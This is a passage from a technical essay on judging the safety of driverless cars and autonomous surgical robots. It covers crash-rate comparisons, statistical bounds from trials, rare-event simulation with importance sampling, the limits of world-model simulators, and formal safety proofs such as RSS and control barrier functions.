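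Those judgements rest on descriptions the company wrote. Jang tested how much the wording matters by comparing the language model's interpretation of the descriptions with the recorded points of contact. The automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes according to the contact points, but the model identified only seven of them from the descriptions.

Rear-end crashes allow a comparison based on contact points instead. Among human drivers, there is one striking vehicle for every one struck. For driverless cars of all companies, Jang found a ratio of striking to struck vehicles of 0.12 (0.05 to 0.23), so they were struck about eight times for each time they struck another vehicle. Abrupt braking could also lower this ratio, because it makes a car more likely to be hit from behind without making it safer. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40% less often per mile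 than human-driven ones, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more, so it doesn't rule it out.

Driverless cars may also contribute to crashes in which nothing hits them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In one, an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and crashes in which nothing touches its car. The contact rule is consistent with how police records treat human drivers, but it would still hide real harm if driverless cars stop in awkward places more often than people do.

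### Other objections to the comparison

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, with nobody inside to injure. Jang measured the effect in serious rear-end and other crashes across all companies. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the crashes with human drivers and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is convincing for the overall result, but passengers cannot assume that the 82% reduction in injury crashes applies to occupied cars.

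Critics also object to using the average driver as the standard. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its title, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating a population that includes drunk and distracted drivers doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough illustration, suppose impaired and distracted driving makes up 10% of miles and causes half of all injury crashes. The crash rate for the remaining driving would then be 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the average. Waymo's rate is 18% of the average, so it would still be 68% lower. The UN rules and British law both refer to a competent and careful driver, and this record suggests Waymo could meet such a standard if somebody defined it in numbers.

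Robotaxis might also add traffic. At 18% of the human rate, 5.6 Waymo miles cause as many injury crashes as one human mile. The service therefore reduces these crashes if it drives fewer than 5.6 miles, including the miles between passengers, for each mile of human driving it replaces. When a robotaxi trip replaces a train journey or a walk, it replaces no human driving, so every mile adds risk. Waymo gets this arithmetic wrong when it argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service increased the number of crashes.

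These figures apply only to the conditions in which Waymo collected them. The cities where it operates have little snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. The comparison also pools many software versions, so it measures the past fleet's average performance rather than that of the current version.

### What the record says about deaths

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that a low rate of ordinary crashes does not show a low rate of deaths, because a machine's rare failures could be unusually deadly. Waymo does not list fatal crashes separately and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

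The IIHS benchmark for human drivers is 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the national death rate of 1.10, mainly because it counts each vehicle in a crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none a third of the time.

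Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo cars were involved in at least two over the same distance. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck him. Waymo counts only three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless some police reports are still missing.

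With two events, the multiplier from the Poisson calculation is 6.30, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2.2 per 100 million miles takes 286 million miles. Waymo was 15 million miles short. With three events, the multiplier is 7.75 and the distance is 352 million miles. The data therefore come close to showing that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human-driven ones, but they do not support any estimate of how many fewer.

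The severity of the injuries is some evidence against Koopman's worry. Serious cases made up 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 5.7% of those expected from human drivers, whereas a machine with rare but deadly failures would have a higher share than humans. But three serious crashes are too few to settle the matter. A later death also shows how hard crashes are to interpret. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's method uses the worst injury in the whole sequence regardless of cause, so such a death would count against Waymo.

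### Fleets that publish no mileage

Waymo is the only company that voluntarily provides its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The public has crash reports for the other companies but can't calculate their crash rates. Zoox had ten crashes from 2021 to 2024 that Teoh and colleagues considered reportable or possibly reportable, and Cruise had 50 such crashes, 41 of them with no driver in the car. Zoox's rate would be one crash per million miles, far better than human drivers, if its cars drove ten million miles, but five per million, worse than human drivers, if they drove two million.

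Comparing the types of crash doesn't require mileage data. Jang did this for all companies and found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of their crashes as of human drivers' crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was similarly low. These shares don't measure how often the cars crash, and they mostly reflect Waymo's crashes. Jang notes that companies code driverless operation differently, and that the reports marked as having no operator include 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

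Human supervision also makes crash records harder to interpret, because the records don't show how safe the software would be alone. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. It also publishes the distance between crashes for customers using its driver-assistance software, who are supposed to watch the road. Suppose the software alone would crash every 50,000 miles and the supervisor prevents 99 crashes in 100. Together they would crash once every five million miles and look much safer than an ordinary driver, but without the supervisor the car would crash 100 times as often. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early study of San Francisco, found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers did, but this doesn't show how often the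 cars would have crashed without one.

Chinese operators such as Baidu and Pony.ai announce how many rides they have given and the total distance driven. To judge safety from these figures, an outsider would also need a complete list of crashes with their severity, and a benchmark from the same streets. A crash rate from Wuhan can't be compared with one from Phoenix, because traffic and reporting practices differ.

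### Robots that stitch and clip by themselves

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, stitches two ends of bowel together, a task in which one loose stitch can leak and cause a fatal infection. In *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016), Shademan, Decker and colleagues marked the bowel with fluorescent dots so that a camera could follow it as it moved. Software planned the stitches, and the robot placed them under a surgeon's supervision. On bowel removed from pigs, the robot's stitches were more even than surgeons', and its joins withstood higher pressure before leaking. The team then operated on four living pigs through an open incision and followed them for a week.

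Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis*, repeated the task through small incisions, again in four living pigs with a week of follow-up. The robot proposed plans, a person chose one, and software tracked the bowel as it moved with the animal's breathing. Both experiments dealt with living, moving tissue, but a perfect record in four animals rules out only failure rates above 53%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 3% of joins leak would require 99 joins in a row without a leak.

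STAR follows a plan that its engineers' algorithms compute, whereas SRT-H, the system in the gallbladder experiment, learned from demonstrations. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SRT-H: A hierarchical framework for autonomous surgery via language-conditioned imitation learning*. One neural network takes the camera images and produces an instruction in ordinary language, such as an instruction to place the next clip or correct an arm's position. A second network converts the instruction and the images into movements. The team trained both on about 17 hours of demonstrations with gallbladders from pigs. The robot then completed a 17-step sequence of gripping, clipping and cutting the duct and the artery on all eight test organs without help.

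The upper bound on the robot's failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. Counting the 136 steps as separate trials would reduce this to about 2% per step, but steps on the same organ share its anatomy and aren't independent. The robot also had to correct its own errors about six times per procedure. This ability to recover from errors is the experiment's main advance, but a bad grip that only delays the robot by a few seconds on a dead organ might tear an artery in a patient.

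Experiments on dead tissue leave out much of what makes the operation dangerous. The tissue doesn't move with breathing or a heartbeat. It also doesn't bleed, so blood never covers the camera or forces the robot to act quickly, although the team tested the robot with dye that changed the tissue's appearance. Organs from healthy pigs rarely have the inflammation, scarring or unusually placed ducts that raise the risk in people. The robot also skipped the dissection that exposes the duct and artery, during which a surgeon may mistake one structure for another. "Success" in the experiment means that the robot finished the steps, because dead tissue can't show whether a patient would have recovered or developed a bile leak days later.

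Researchers can reintroduce some of these difficulties one at a time. In *Autonomous medical needle steering in vivo* (2023), for example, Kuntz, Emerson and colleagues had a robot guide a flexible needle around blood vessels in the lungs of living pigs. The robot advanced the needle only during safe periods of the breathing cycle and replanned the path as the tissue shifted.

### What trials in patients have found

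In randomised trials, robots have already cut patients by themselves, following plans that surgeons approved and with no learned component choosing the cuts. *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003) reports a trial that assigned 154 patients to a surgeon or to ROBODOC, the bone-milling robot that later served as a predicate for the TSolution One. The robot placed the implant more accurately, but the new hip dislocated in 11 of the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. The team attributed the dislocations to damage to the muscles around the joint. The robot would have met a guarantee to stay within a millimetre of the plan, even though its patients did worse.

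In 13 of the 74 robotic operations, the system failed and the surgeon finished by hand. The dislocation figure leaves these patients out. A trial should keep them in the robot's group, because otherwise a robot that hands over its hardest cases will appear safer than it is.

The result was better for Aquablation, a treatment for an enlarged prostate. The surgeon outlines the tissue on an ultrasound image, and a robot removes it with a high-pressure jet of water. In the WATER trial, Gilling, Barber and colleagues (2018) assigned 181 men to the robot or to standard surgery in a two-to-one ratio. Neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them afterwards knew which treatment they had received. By three months, 26% of the robot's patients and 42% of those who had standard surgery had experienced a complication that the trial counted. Because complications were this common, 181 patients were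 enough to detect the difference. Symptoms improved about equally in both groups.

### Designing a trial for a learned surgical robot

A trial of a system like SRT-H should begin with a stage in which the software only records what it would do next while a surgeon operates. Independent surgeons judge its choices without knowing whether they came from the software or a person. In the second stage, the robot carries out single actions after the surgeon approves them. In the third, it operates by itself while the surgeon watches and can interrupt. The team moves to the next stage only after meeting criteria it fixed in advance, and it changes the software only between stages so that each stage's results come from a single version.

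A supervised trial has to count every veto and interruption as an outcome, because it measures the robot and surgeon together, as Tesla's figures do for car and driver. A low injury rate alone is therefore weak evidence of the robot's own safety. If surgeons interrupt 2% of the robot's cuts and independent reviewers find that half of those cuts would have injured the patient, the robot's injury rate without supervision would be at least 1% per cut, even if no patient was hurt in the trial.

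The stopping rule should protect the first patients without ending the trial over bad luck. If the acceptable injury rate is 0.3%, the trial could pause as soon as two of the first 100 patients are injured. A robot with exactly the acceptable injury rate would trigger this pause 4% of the time, and one with ten times that rate would trigger it 80% of the time. An independent committee should decide whether to resume, because the developer has a financial interest in continuing.

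Eventually the developer needs to compare the robot with surgeons by randomly assigning similar patients to each. Excluding a doubling of the rate of bile duct injury from 0.3% to 0.6%, with 95% confidence and 80% power, requires about 4,100 patients in each group. The developer can start with a more common outcome. If 10% of patients have some complication after surgery, about 450 in each group are enough to exclude an increase of five percentage points. This smaller trial could justify wider supervised use, but a robot could pass it and still injure the bile duct several times as often as surgeons do.

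### How much evidence each field has

Miles driven and operations performed can be compared by the number of harmful events people would be expected to cause while doing the same work. Once that number reaches three, a record with no such events begins to support, at 95% confidence, a claim of matching human performance.

| Record | Harm | Expected from people | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Injury crash | 1,024 | 183 |
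| Waymo, 271 million miles | Fatal crash | About 6 | 2 or 3 |
| WATER trial, 116 men treated by robot | Complication within three months | About 49 | About 30 |
| ROBODOC trial, 61 completed operations | Hip dislocation | About 2 | 11 |
| SRT-H, 8 pig gallbladders | Bile duct injury at a rate of 0.3% | 0.024 | Not measurable in dead tissue |

SRT-H would need about 125 times as many procedures, all in living patients and all without an injury, to reach three. Waymo collects data faster because its cars already carry paying passengers without supervision. They drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months that Understanding AI reviewed. A surgical robot can't build a record that way until a trial has justified letting it operate on people.

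## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A developer can run a simulated car or robot millions of times without endangering anyone. But in a faithful simulation, failures are as rare as they are on the road. If each independent run fails with probability R, the failure rate measured over n runs has a relative standard error of about

1/√(Rn)

as Garnier shows in *Rare event simulation* (2020). Getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 failures. If R is one in a million, that means 100 million runs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, needed 26 hours for 2,000 runs of a commercial truck's driving software. At that pace, 100 million runs would take 150 years.

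### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Let x stand for everything random in a run, such as sensor noise and the behaviour of other drivers, and let p(x) be its natural probability density. Let f(x) be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. For any other density q(x) that is positive wherever a failure is possible,

R = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = ∫ f(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

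The second integral is an average over runs drawn from q, so the developer can estimate it by drawing n runs from q, adding up the likelihood ratios w(x) = p(x)/q(x) of the runs that fail, and dividing by n. If a failure is a thousand times more likely under q than under p, it gets a weight of 1/1000.

The standard example is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 4.75, which is about one in a million. Suppose the developer samples from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead of 0, with the same spread. The likelihood ratio is then

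w(x) = exp(−4.75x + 4.75²/2)

About half the runs now exceed 4.75, and their average weight is about two in a million, so the estimate is about one in a million. Its accuracy depends on how much the weights vary, counting non-failures as zero. If c is 4.75 and Q(c) is the original probability of exceeding c, the average squared weight per run is exp(c²)Q(2c). Dividing by Q(c)² gives 6.38, and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.38 per run. An error of 10% therefore requires 5.38/0.1², or about 540 runs, instead of 100 million.

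The ideal q would produce only failures, in their natural proportions, and a single run would then give R exactly. But writing it down requires already knowing R, so practical methods try to approximate the ideal q.

### How a bad sampling distribution hides failures

Suppose x is the error in a truck's measurement of where a neighbouring car is, and the truck also crashes when x is below −4.25. That adds 10.7 crashes per million runs, so the true rate is 11.7 per million. A sampling distribution centred on 4.75 almost never produces a value below −4.25, so the 540 runs would still give an estimate of about one crash per million, with an apparent error of 10%. The developer calculates that error from the same runs that missed the second kind of crash, so it doesn't reflect the missed crashes.

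*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports the same problem in a test with three failure regions. A method that adapted its sampling distribution missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. A distribution with heavier tails, which samples extreme values more often, helped find the third region.

One safeguard is to draw some runs, say half, from the natural distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, which stops a single odd run from dominating the result. But this doesn't reliably find the missing region. Of 540 runs, 270 would be natural, and the chance that any of them hits the second kind of crash is 0.3%. A larger batch of natural runs is a better check. In 300,000 of them, the developer should expect about 0.3 crashes if the estimate is right and 3.5 if the true rate is 11.7 per million.

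Long runs cause a different problem, because a run's weight is the product of the likelihood ratios at each step. If q shifts the noise by half a standard deviation at every step, the average squared weight is 12 after ten steps and about 70 billion after 100. A few runs then dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses this with a sampling distribution that depends on the current situation and adapts as runs accumulate.

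### Finding failures is a different task

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Engineers need the first two to repair a system, but they need the third to support a claim that its failure rate is tolerable. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also separates searching for failures from estimating their probability.

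Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A second program learns by trial and error to disturb the system. It receives a penalty for each unlikely disturbance and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure, so it learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible. Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this method to find near mid-air collisions in a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

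Warner and colleagues tried this on driving software from Torc Robotics, which helped write and fund the study. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of a truck on a highway, and the testing program adds noise to the car's position as the truck perceives it. They compared stress testing with plain simulation and with diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far.

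| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | None | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 95% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3% | $0.52 |

The 95% is not the truck's failure rate, because the program searched for noise that would cause collisions. Only the plain runs bound that rate directly. The 2,000 plain runs had no collisions, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% per cut-in, at 95% confidence and under the assumed noise.

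Stress testing found collisions with little computation, but most followed a similar pattern and required noise that was much less likely than in the diffusion model's collisions. A developer who used its output as a sampling distribution could therefore miss other kinds of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had already found that the method tends to find similar crashes and crashes that no driver could avoid. They changed the penalties to steer the search elsewhere. Warner and colleagues judged four of the diffusion model's nine collisions unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough. The other five came from faults in the planning software, which engineers can fix.

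### Methods that estimate the rate

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (2021) describes the principle, which is to multiply the conditional probabilities of the steps. Suppose one run in ten brings a car within five metres of another road user, one in ten of those brings it within three metres, and so on through six stages to a collision. The probability of a collision in any one run is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

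To get enough runs for each stage, the software makes small random changes to the runs that passed the previous stage. It keeps the changed runs that still pass, using an acceptance rule that preserves their natural proportions. If all the runs were independent, 5,400 per stage, or 32,400 in total, would give an error of 10%. In practice it takes more runs, because the changed runs resemble the originals.

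The method works badly if danger doesn't build up through the chosen stages. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the distance to the nearest visible road user may look normal until the last second, so the early stages may discard the runs in which this happens. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling to reduce the risk of missing a kind of failure.

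Learned adversarial traffic applies importance sampling to other drivers. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built a model of natural traffic from recorded highway driving in Michigan. Every second, each simulated car chooses one of 33 manoeuvres, such as a lane change or a particular acceleration, with probabilities that match how often real drivers choose each one in the same situation. The team then multiplied each manoeuvre's natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the tested car. At dangerous moments, the most threatening neighbouring car chooses partly according to this product, while the other cars drive naturally. Only about 1.6% of the manoeuvres near the tested car change, so there are few likelihood ratios to multiply.

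One of the two test cars crashed in 4.6% of the adversarial runs, each 400 metres long, which is about one crash every five miles. The weighted estimate was one crash every 1.54 million miles. This matched the estimate from plain simulation within the chosen precision, overall and for each of five crash types. Plain simulation needed 141 million runs and the adversarial version about 23,000, a speed-up of roughly 6,000 times. For the other car, the speed-up was about 500 times.

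The same group published a more powerful version in *Nature* in 2023. The adversarial drivers trained only on the dangerous moments in the data, and a real car drove on test tracks while its software reacted to virtual traffic. According to *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), from Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, the method reduced the miles required by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. At that rate, 275 million miles of testing would shrink to 27,500.

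That would be a large saving, but it covers only failures the traffic model can produce. The 2021 data came from dry highways in daylight, and both tested cars were research models. A model of how cars change lanes can't estimate how often a camera misses a child at dusk. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) also acknowledge that importance sampling can become very inefficient in complex scenes, and that many existing methods handle only short scenarios with few moving objects.

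### Learned world models as simulators

A conventional simulator computes motion and images from equations and 3D models that engineers wrote. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to generate what the sensors would detect next, given the car's actions. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates both camera and lidar data. It can simulate events that Waymo's cars have hardly ever encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

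Model-generated scenes, such as a car meeting an elephant in Phoenix, are useful for finding failures. They don't provide a failure rate by themselves, because importance sampling needs the natural probability of each scene. Nobody knows that probability for the elephant scene, and it can't be inferred from how often the model generates one.

Realistic video is also weak evidence that the simulated world responds correctly. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compared two driving world models and found that the one with better video followed the car's commanded actions less well. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, also questions whether better video scores mean a better simulator. Oefinger and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which come mostly from people driving normally. If the tested software swerves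 in a way those drivers rarely did, the world model has little data for predicting what happens next, and it could generate a scene in which all the other road users get out of the way.

Some researchers have proposed five levels of evidence for driving simulators that generate video. The first requires only that the video be coherent. The second requires that different actions lead to different outcomes. At the third, the developer declares the conditions and the length of run for which the simulator's responses match reality, and the model rejects anything else. The fourth requires a way to tell simulator errors from driving errors. At the fifth, simulated results demonstrably predict real ones within the declared conditions, and the researchers would accept the results as evidence of safety only at this level. The order is sensible, although they have so far measured only the lower levels.

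Some developers have begun to compare simulated and real results. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) ranked six versions of Xiaomi's driving software in a world model and in real cars. The rankings agreed, with correlations of magnitude 0.88 for dangerous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking. With only six versions, the 95% interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. A correct ranking also doesn't establish the failure rate, because a simulator that missed nine in ten failures from every version would still rank them correctly.

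*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) uses a more direct check, giving the same planning software an original camera image and the simulator's version of it. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of images. This is good enough for much development work, but if the failure rate is one in a million, every failure could be among the 1% of images where the decisions differed.

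### How simulator error enters the bound

Small errors in a simulator can cause large errors in the estimated probabilities of rare events. In the normal example, if the real sensor noise has a spread 10% larger than the simulated noise, the chance of exceeding 4.75 is 7.9 per million rather than 1.0. The estimate is then too low by a factor of almost eight, even if the developer runs enough simulations to make the sampling error negligible.

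A developer can include simulator error in the claim by running matched tests. The team picks real track or road tests at random, reproduces each one in simulation with the same software version and starting conditions, and compares the outcomes. It must set these tests aside from the data it used to tune the simulator. Let δ be the probability that a case fails in reality but passes in simulation. Every real failure either also fails in simulation or is one of these misses, so

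R_real ≤ R_sim + δ

To have 95% confidence in the sum, the developer can bound each term with 97.5% confidence, which raises the multiplier in the rule of three to 3.7. If 1,000 matched tests reveal no missed failure, δ is at most 0.37%. Adding that to a simulated rate of one in a million gives a bound of 0.37%, almost all of which comes from uncertainty about the simulator. Lowering the bound on δ to one in a million would take 3.7 million matched tests with no missed failure, about as many tests as it would take to check the claim directly.

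Developers can avoid this problem by simulating only the dangerous part of driving and estimating from other data how often it occurs. Suppose road data show one dangerous cut-in per 100,000 miles, and the 1,000 matched tests are a representative sample of such cut-ins. The simulator then misses at most 0.0037 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per mile, or 3.7 per 100 million miles. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes over that distance, so the bound is small enough to be useful. Other dangerous situations need their own matched tests, and the developer needs separate evidence for situations nobody has listed.

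Crashes are too rare to compare directly in most tests, so developers also compare braking times, gaps between vehicles and other events that precede a crash. The vehicles should be able to react to one another in these comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) criticises the common practice of measuring how far predicted paths lie from recorded ones, because this distance correlates poorly with the quality of an interactive simulation.

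The UN rules allow virtual tests if the manufacturer shows that its tools are credible. The criteria in earlier UN guidance on validating automated driving are what a simulation can represent, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the particular test. The manufacturer chooses the accuracy thresholds and must justify them. Proposals from spring 2026 on GlobalAutoRegs add that virtual confirmatory tests should stay within the "scope and capability" of the tools. They also refer to a laboratory standard for traceable and reproducible measurements, but don't require accreditation. A simulator could meet all these expectations and still have an error too large to support the claimed failure rate, so the assessor should ask for the bound on δ.

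### Surgical simulators, phantoms and removed organs

Bone is relatively easy to simulate because it barely deforms. A scan gives its shape, and engineers can measure the finished cut and compare it with the prediction. But an accurate simulation of the cut would not have predicted the dislocated hips in the ROBODOC trial, which the surgeons attributed to damaged muscle.

Engineers usually simulate soft tissue with the finite element method, which divides an organ into thousands of small blocks and calculates how each one stretches under the forces from its neighbours and the instruments. The calculation needs the tissue's stiffness, which varies greatly between patients. A healthy liver measures around 5 kilopascals on an ultrasound stiffness test and a cirrhotic one often more than 12. Tissue also stiffens as it stretches, relaxes if the instrument holds it, and has layers that slide over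 each other. Faster simulators simplify these effects, which may be acceptable for training a robot but adds to δ when the developer uses the simulation results as evidence.

Cutting is harder to simulate. The software has to split the blocks that make up the simulated tissue along the blade's path, and the thin slivers this creates can make the calculation unstable. The place where tissue tears also depends on small weaknesses that no scan shows. Errors carry forward, because the robot plans its next movement based on how the last cut left the tissue.

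Bleeding adds a moving fluid whose flow depends on blood pressure, the size of the hole and clotting. The robot's attempts to grip or clip the vessel also change the flow. A simulator can produce blood that looks realistic but flows at the wrong rate, much as a world model can produce traffic that looks realistic but reacts wrongly.

Physical models avoid some of these calculations. A phantom is an artificial organ, usually made of silicone or gel in a mould based on a patient's scan. Its maker knows exactly where every duct is, so engineers can measure a robot's errors to a fraction of a millimetre. They can also repeat the same case many times. Phantoms suit tests of registration and needle placement, but most don't tear, burn or separate into layers as living tissue does. Organs removed from animals have real layers and natural variation, but their stiffness changes after death. Pumping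 fluid through their vessels imitates bleeding but doesn't reproduce clotting or the body's response to blood loss.

Importance sampling works with phantoms too. Suppose 5% of patients have an unusual duct, and the team makes 100 phantoms with the unusual duct and 100 with the usual one. Each failure on an unusual phantom gets a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and each failure on a usual one gets 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. If the robot cuts the wrong structure in ten unusual phantoms and no usual ones, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.1/200, or 0.5%. The team can fix the fault that the unusual phantoms exposed. But 100 tests without a failure on usual anatomy only rule out failure rates above about 3% for the 95% of patients who have it. Claiming a failure rate below 0.3% would still require about a thousand such tests, and evidence that the robot fails on phantoms whenever it would fail on patients.

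## Proving that a controller stays within safe limits

A proof that a controller is safe covers every run its model allows, including those too rare to turn up in simulation. It needs a model of how the machine moves, a set of safe states, and an argument that no action the controller may take leads out of that set.

The proof is usually by induction. The machine starts in a set of safe states, and every control cycle that starts in the set also ends in it, so the machine never leaves the set. Most of the work is in choosing the set. It may contain only states from which the controller can still avoid harm, so it has to depend on speed as well as position. For example, it must exclude a car following one metre behind another at motorway speed, even though the two aren't touching, because the car behind will hit the one in front if the front car brakes hard.

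### Safe following distance

The best-known proofs about driving concern Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the shortest safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction as

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

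or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. The rule that Lin and colleagues took from German law has the same form but leaves out the acceleration.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

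d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres

or about 40.4 metres. The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it responds, by which time it has reached 21 metres per second, and another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres.

When the gap falls below the safe distance d, the rear car must respond within time ρ by braking at a rate of b or harder, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction over time. The gap must fall below d before a collision can happen, and at the moment it does, there is still just enough room for this response. With several cars nearby, the controller calculates the highest safe acceleration with respect to each one and stays within the lowest of these limits.

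Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their proof depends on the fact that, at every moment, the rear car braking at b would stop no further along the road than the front car braking at B. They also proved that the distance is the smallest possible, because with any shorter gap some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. They proved another theorem for cars driving towards each other, which at these speeds need about 131 metres if both brake at 4. They left sideways movement for future work. A car has to stop before it can reverse along the road, which simplifies the proof, but it can change direction sideways without stopping.

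If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance becomes 45.4 metres, and a car following at 40.4 metres could hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake. Assuming a very high value for this maximum braking, B, is safer, but in the extreme the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary and keep 65.4 metres away, which would disrupt traffic. The researchers want regulators to set the values. The UN rules for automated driving are qualitative, so for now the manufacturer has to choose.

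On a wet road that halves the braking of both cars, the safe distance rises to 70.5 metres. Strauss and Mitsch left tyre friction out of their model because with it the equations of motion would no longer have a simple solution. Instead, they used the proof to derive monitors, formulas that compare each control cycle with what the model allows. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, and braking then would have prevented the collision. A similar monitor could detect that a car on ice is slowing less than the model predicts, but by then the car may already be too close to the one ahead.

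RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from driving into it. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) adds that the proofs generally need every road user to obey certain constraints, which it calls the responsibility principles. A tolerable rate of harm, however, counts everyone who gets hurt, whoever was to blame. Going by the IIHS reviewers' judgements, a guarantee about fault would mainly concern ten of the 64 Waymo crashes.

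### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, is a number computed from the machine's state that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh. In every safe state, the machine must have at least one command available that satisfies the condition. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks as h approaches zero. Even in the worst case, h decays as e^(−αt) and never becomes negative.

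Engineers use the condition in a safety filter, which sits between the controller and the motors. In each cycle, the filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested:

minimise |u − u_requested|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For many robots the condition is linear in the command u, which makes the problem quick to solve. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the filter works regardless of the controller's design. The proof concerns only the filter and the machine's motion, so the filter suits learned controllers.

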